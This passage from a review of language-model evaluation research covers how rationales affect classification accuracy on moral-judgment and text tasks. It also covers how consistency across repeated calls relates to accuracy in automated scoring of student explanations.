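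Short rationales had a more mixed effect than the averages suggest. Adding them to the examples raised accuracy on Scruples by 3.3 points for GPT-4.1, 8.5 for Claude and 12.7 for Gemini, but lowered it by 5.7 for DeepSeek. On ETHICS they made almost no difference overall. The examples came from the datasets used for testing, so they may have taught the models how the forum behind Scruples assigns blame. The role template also had an advantage, though a smaller one, because Thomas and colleagues report choosing the model's acknowledgement of its role from about ten candidates by their accuracy on trial questions.

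The template with two value systems comes closest to a prompt for several perspectives. Compared with asking only for a verdict, it raised accuracy on Scruples for all four models and lowered it on ETHICS for all four. A second viewpoint may be more useful when a story has two sides than when it is only one sentence long. The choice of viewpoint also matters, since replacing conformity, the value the template singles out, with self-direction lowered Claude's score on Scruples by 6.6 points. The role template was more accurate than this one on both datasets and used less than half as many tokens.

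The calibration results for Scruples are hard to use. For Gemini with the thought experiment, the published calibration error is 0.847 and the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) is 0.033. If both scores used the same outcomes, the calibration error could not exceed the square root of the Brier score, about 0.18. The two scores must therefore use different definitions of a correct answer, perhaps because the study uses both the five labels and a simpler split between fault and no fault. The thought experiment has the worst average on one score and the best on the other.

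### When a rationale helps a classifier at all

Short examples from ETHICS resemble many standard classification tasks, in which a model reads a sentence or two and picks a label. For such tasks, even one rationale may lower accuracy. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with labels only and once with a rationale before each label. The rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, even though the model chose each answer by a vote over ten samples.

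The content of the rationales caused the harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless sequences of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of label-only training. They also examined 100 cases in which the model trained on rationales was wrong and the label-trained model was right. The reasoning made no sense in 57 cases, only restated the question in 23, and was sensible but missed the point in 18. In the other two, the verdict didn't follow from the reasoning.

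Some labels are conventions that a model can't work out by reasoning alone. One news item reports that the computer company Sun Microsystems has postponed a user conference. The model reasoned that this was a business decision and chose "business", but the dataset's label is "science and technology". Many readers would accept either. Training on labels teaches a model how the dataset separates such categories, whereas a reasonable argument can easily lead to a different label.

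Zhu and colleagues varied the prompts by having two other people write their own instructions for generating the rationales. On every task tested, whether the rationales helped or harmed stayed the same, which suggests that the original wording didn't cause the harm. But each person's rationales formed a separate training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether merging them would have helped, as merging seven templates did for the image posters.

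Shi and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning before answering depends on the model's size. They tested Qwen1.5 models on five kinds of Chinese language task, including detecting an author's stance and answering questions about a passage. Without extra training, reasoning first made no difference to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but it raised accuracy by 1.2 points at 7 billion and 1.8 at 32 billion. Reasoning without extra training had lowered the scores of most of the small models that judged image persuasiveness.

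After training on the tasks, the models did better when they answered directly. People who checked a sample of the 7-billion-parameter model's errors found that most came from misreading part of the text, not from faulty logic. A rationale for these tasks tends to comment on the whole text when one phrase would settle the answer, and each extra comment is another chance to misread something.

The training method can also limit how much a good rationale helps. Ordinary training averages the loss over all tokens, so if a rationale has 99 tokens and the label has one, the label gets 1% of the weight. Shi and colleagues compared this with a method that calculates the loss for labels and rationales separately and weights the two equally. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

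| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Separate losses, direct answer | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only separate losses consistently beat label-only training, and the gain was small except on the smallest model. The gain came mainly on texts that take longer to explain, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that rationales help more on harder tasks. A rationale is therefore most likely to help a classifier when the case is complex, the model reads well enough to explain it correctly, and training still gives the label enough weight. Using more varied rationales can't make up for a lack of these conditions.

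### Scores that agree with each other

In automated scoring, repeated answers hardly differ, which is the opposite of the problem with the sarcasm predictions. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) used 900 conversations from Khan Academy. In each one, an AI assistant asks a high-school student to explain an answer in algebra or geometry. A scoring model then decides whether the student has met each of two or three criteria. Three trained people also scored every conversation, and their majority decision counted as correct.

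Frohn measured agreement with κ (kappa), which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ measures how much two sets of scores agree beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose a model and a human each mark 70% of the criteria as met. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. Fleiss' κ does the same for more than two sets of scores.

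Frohn ran the same prompt up to seven times at temperature 1. The next table compares how well the runs agreed with each other and with the human scores.

| Model | Agreement among seven calls (Fleiss' κ) | One call against human scores (Cohen's κ) | Vote of seven against human scores (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
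| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Across all group sizes, Fleiss' κ ranged from 0.886 to 0.969. With only two possible scores, chance agreement is at least 50%, so two calls can differ on at most (1 − κ)/2 of the criteria, or about 6% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Frohn's statistical analysis implies that a typical call was wrong about 10% of the time. Most errors must therefore recur from call to call, so voting can correct little. Going from one call to seven did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.379).

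Agreement between calls measures how predictable a model is. A model that always rejects informal wording would be perfectly consistent and still fail many students who had understood the idea. In this study, the two models with the most consistent calls agreed less with the human scores than the two with the least consistent calls. Agreement among the three human scorers also ranged from 0.66 to 0.91, depending on the criterion, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible.

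GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with the human scores was 0.750 for a single call at temperature 1 but only 0.564 at temperature 0. The calls at temperature 1 agreed closely with one another, so removing the randomness should have changed few scores. Something else may have differed between the runs.

More reasoning or a different model was usually a better use of money than more votes. Seven calls to GPT-5.4 cost about $22.50 per thousand criteria and reached a κ of 0.714, while one call at its low reasoning setting cost $3.95 and reached 0.760. But the same setting made the Nano and Mini versions worse, so it needs testing on each model. The highest κ, 0.794, came from one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning, at $3.88 per thousand criteria.

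Different prompts might have produced more disagreement between calls, but Frohn resampled only one prompt. That prompt sets a 25-word limit on reasoning and has the model accept a criterion only if it is confident that the student has understood. Every call therefore starts with the same strictness and has little room to reason differently. A second prompt could have the model look for evidence of understanding in informal language. Specialised prompts similarly helped models check proofs by correcting a shared tendency to accept flawed ones. Frohn cites related evidence from Xue and colleagues, who found that combining five different models improved scoring more than combining five votes from one model, although agreement with human scores remained modest.

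None of these studies tested that idea with prompts. Ruiz and colleagues combined repeated answers to one prompt, as did Frohn. Thomas and colleagues used ten templates but scored each one separately. A direct test would compare the combined answers from several prompts with those from one repeated prompt, using the same budget for both.
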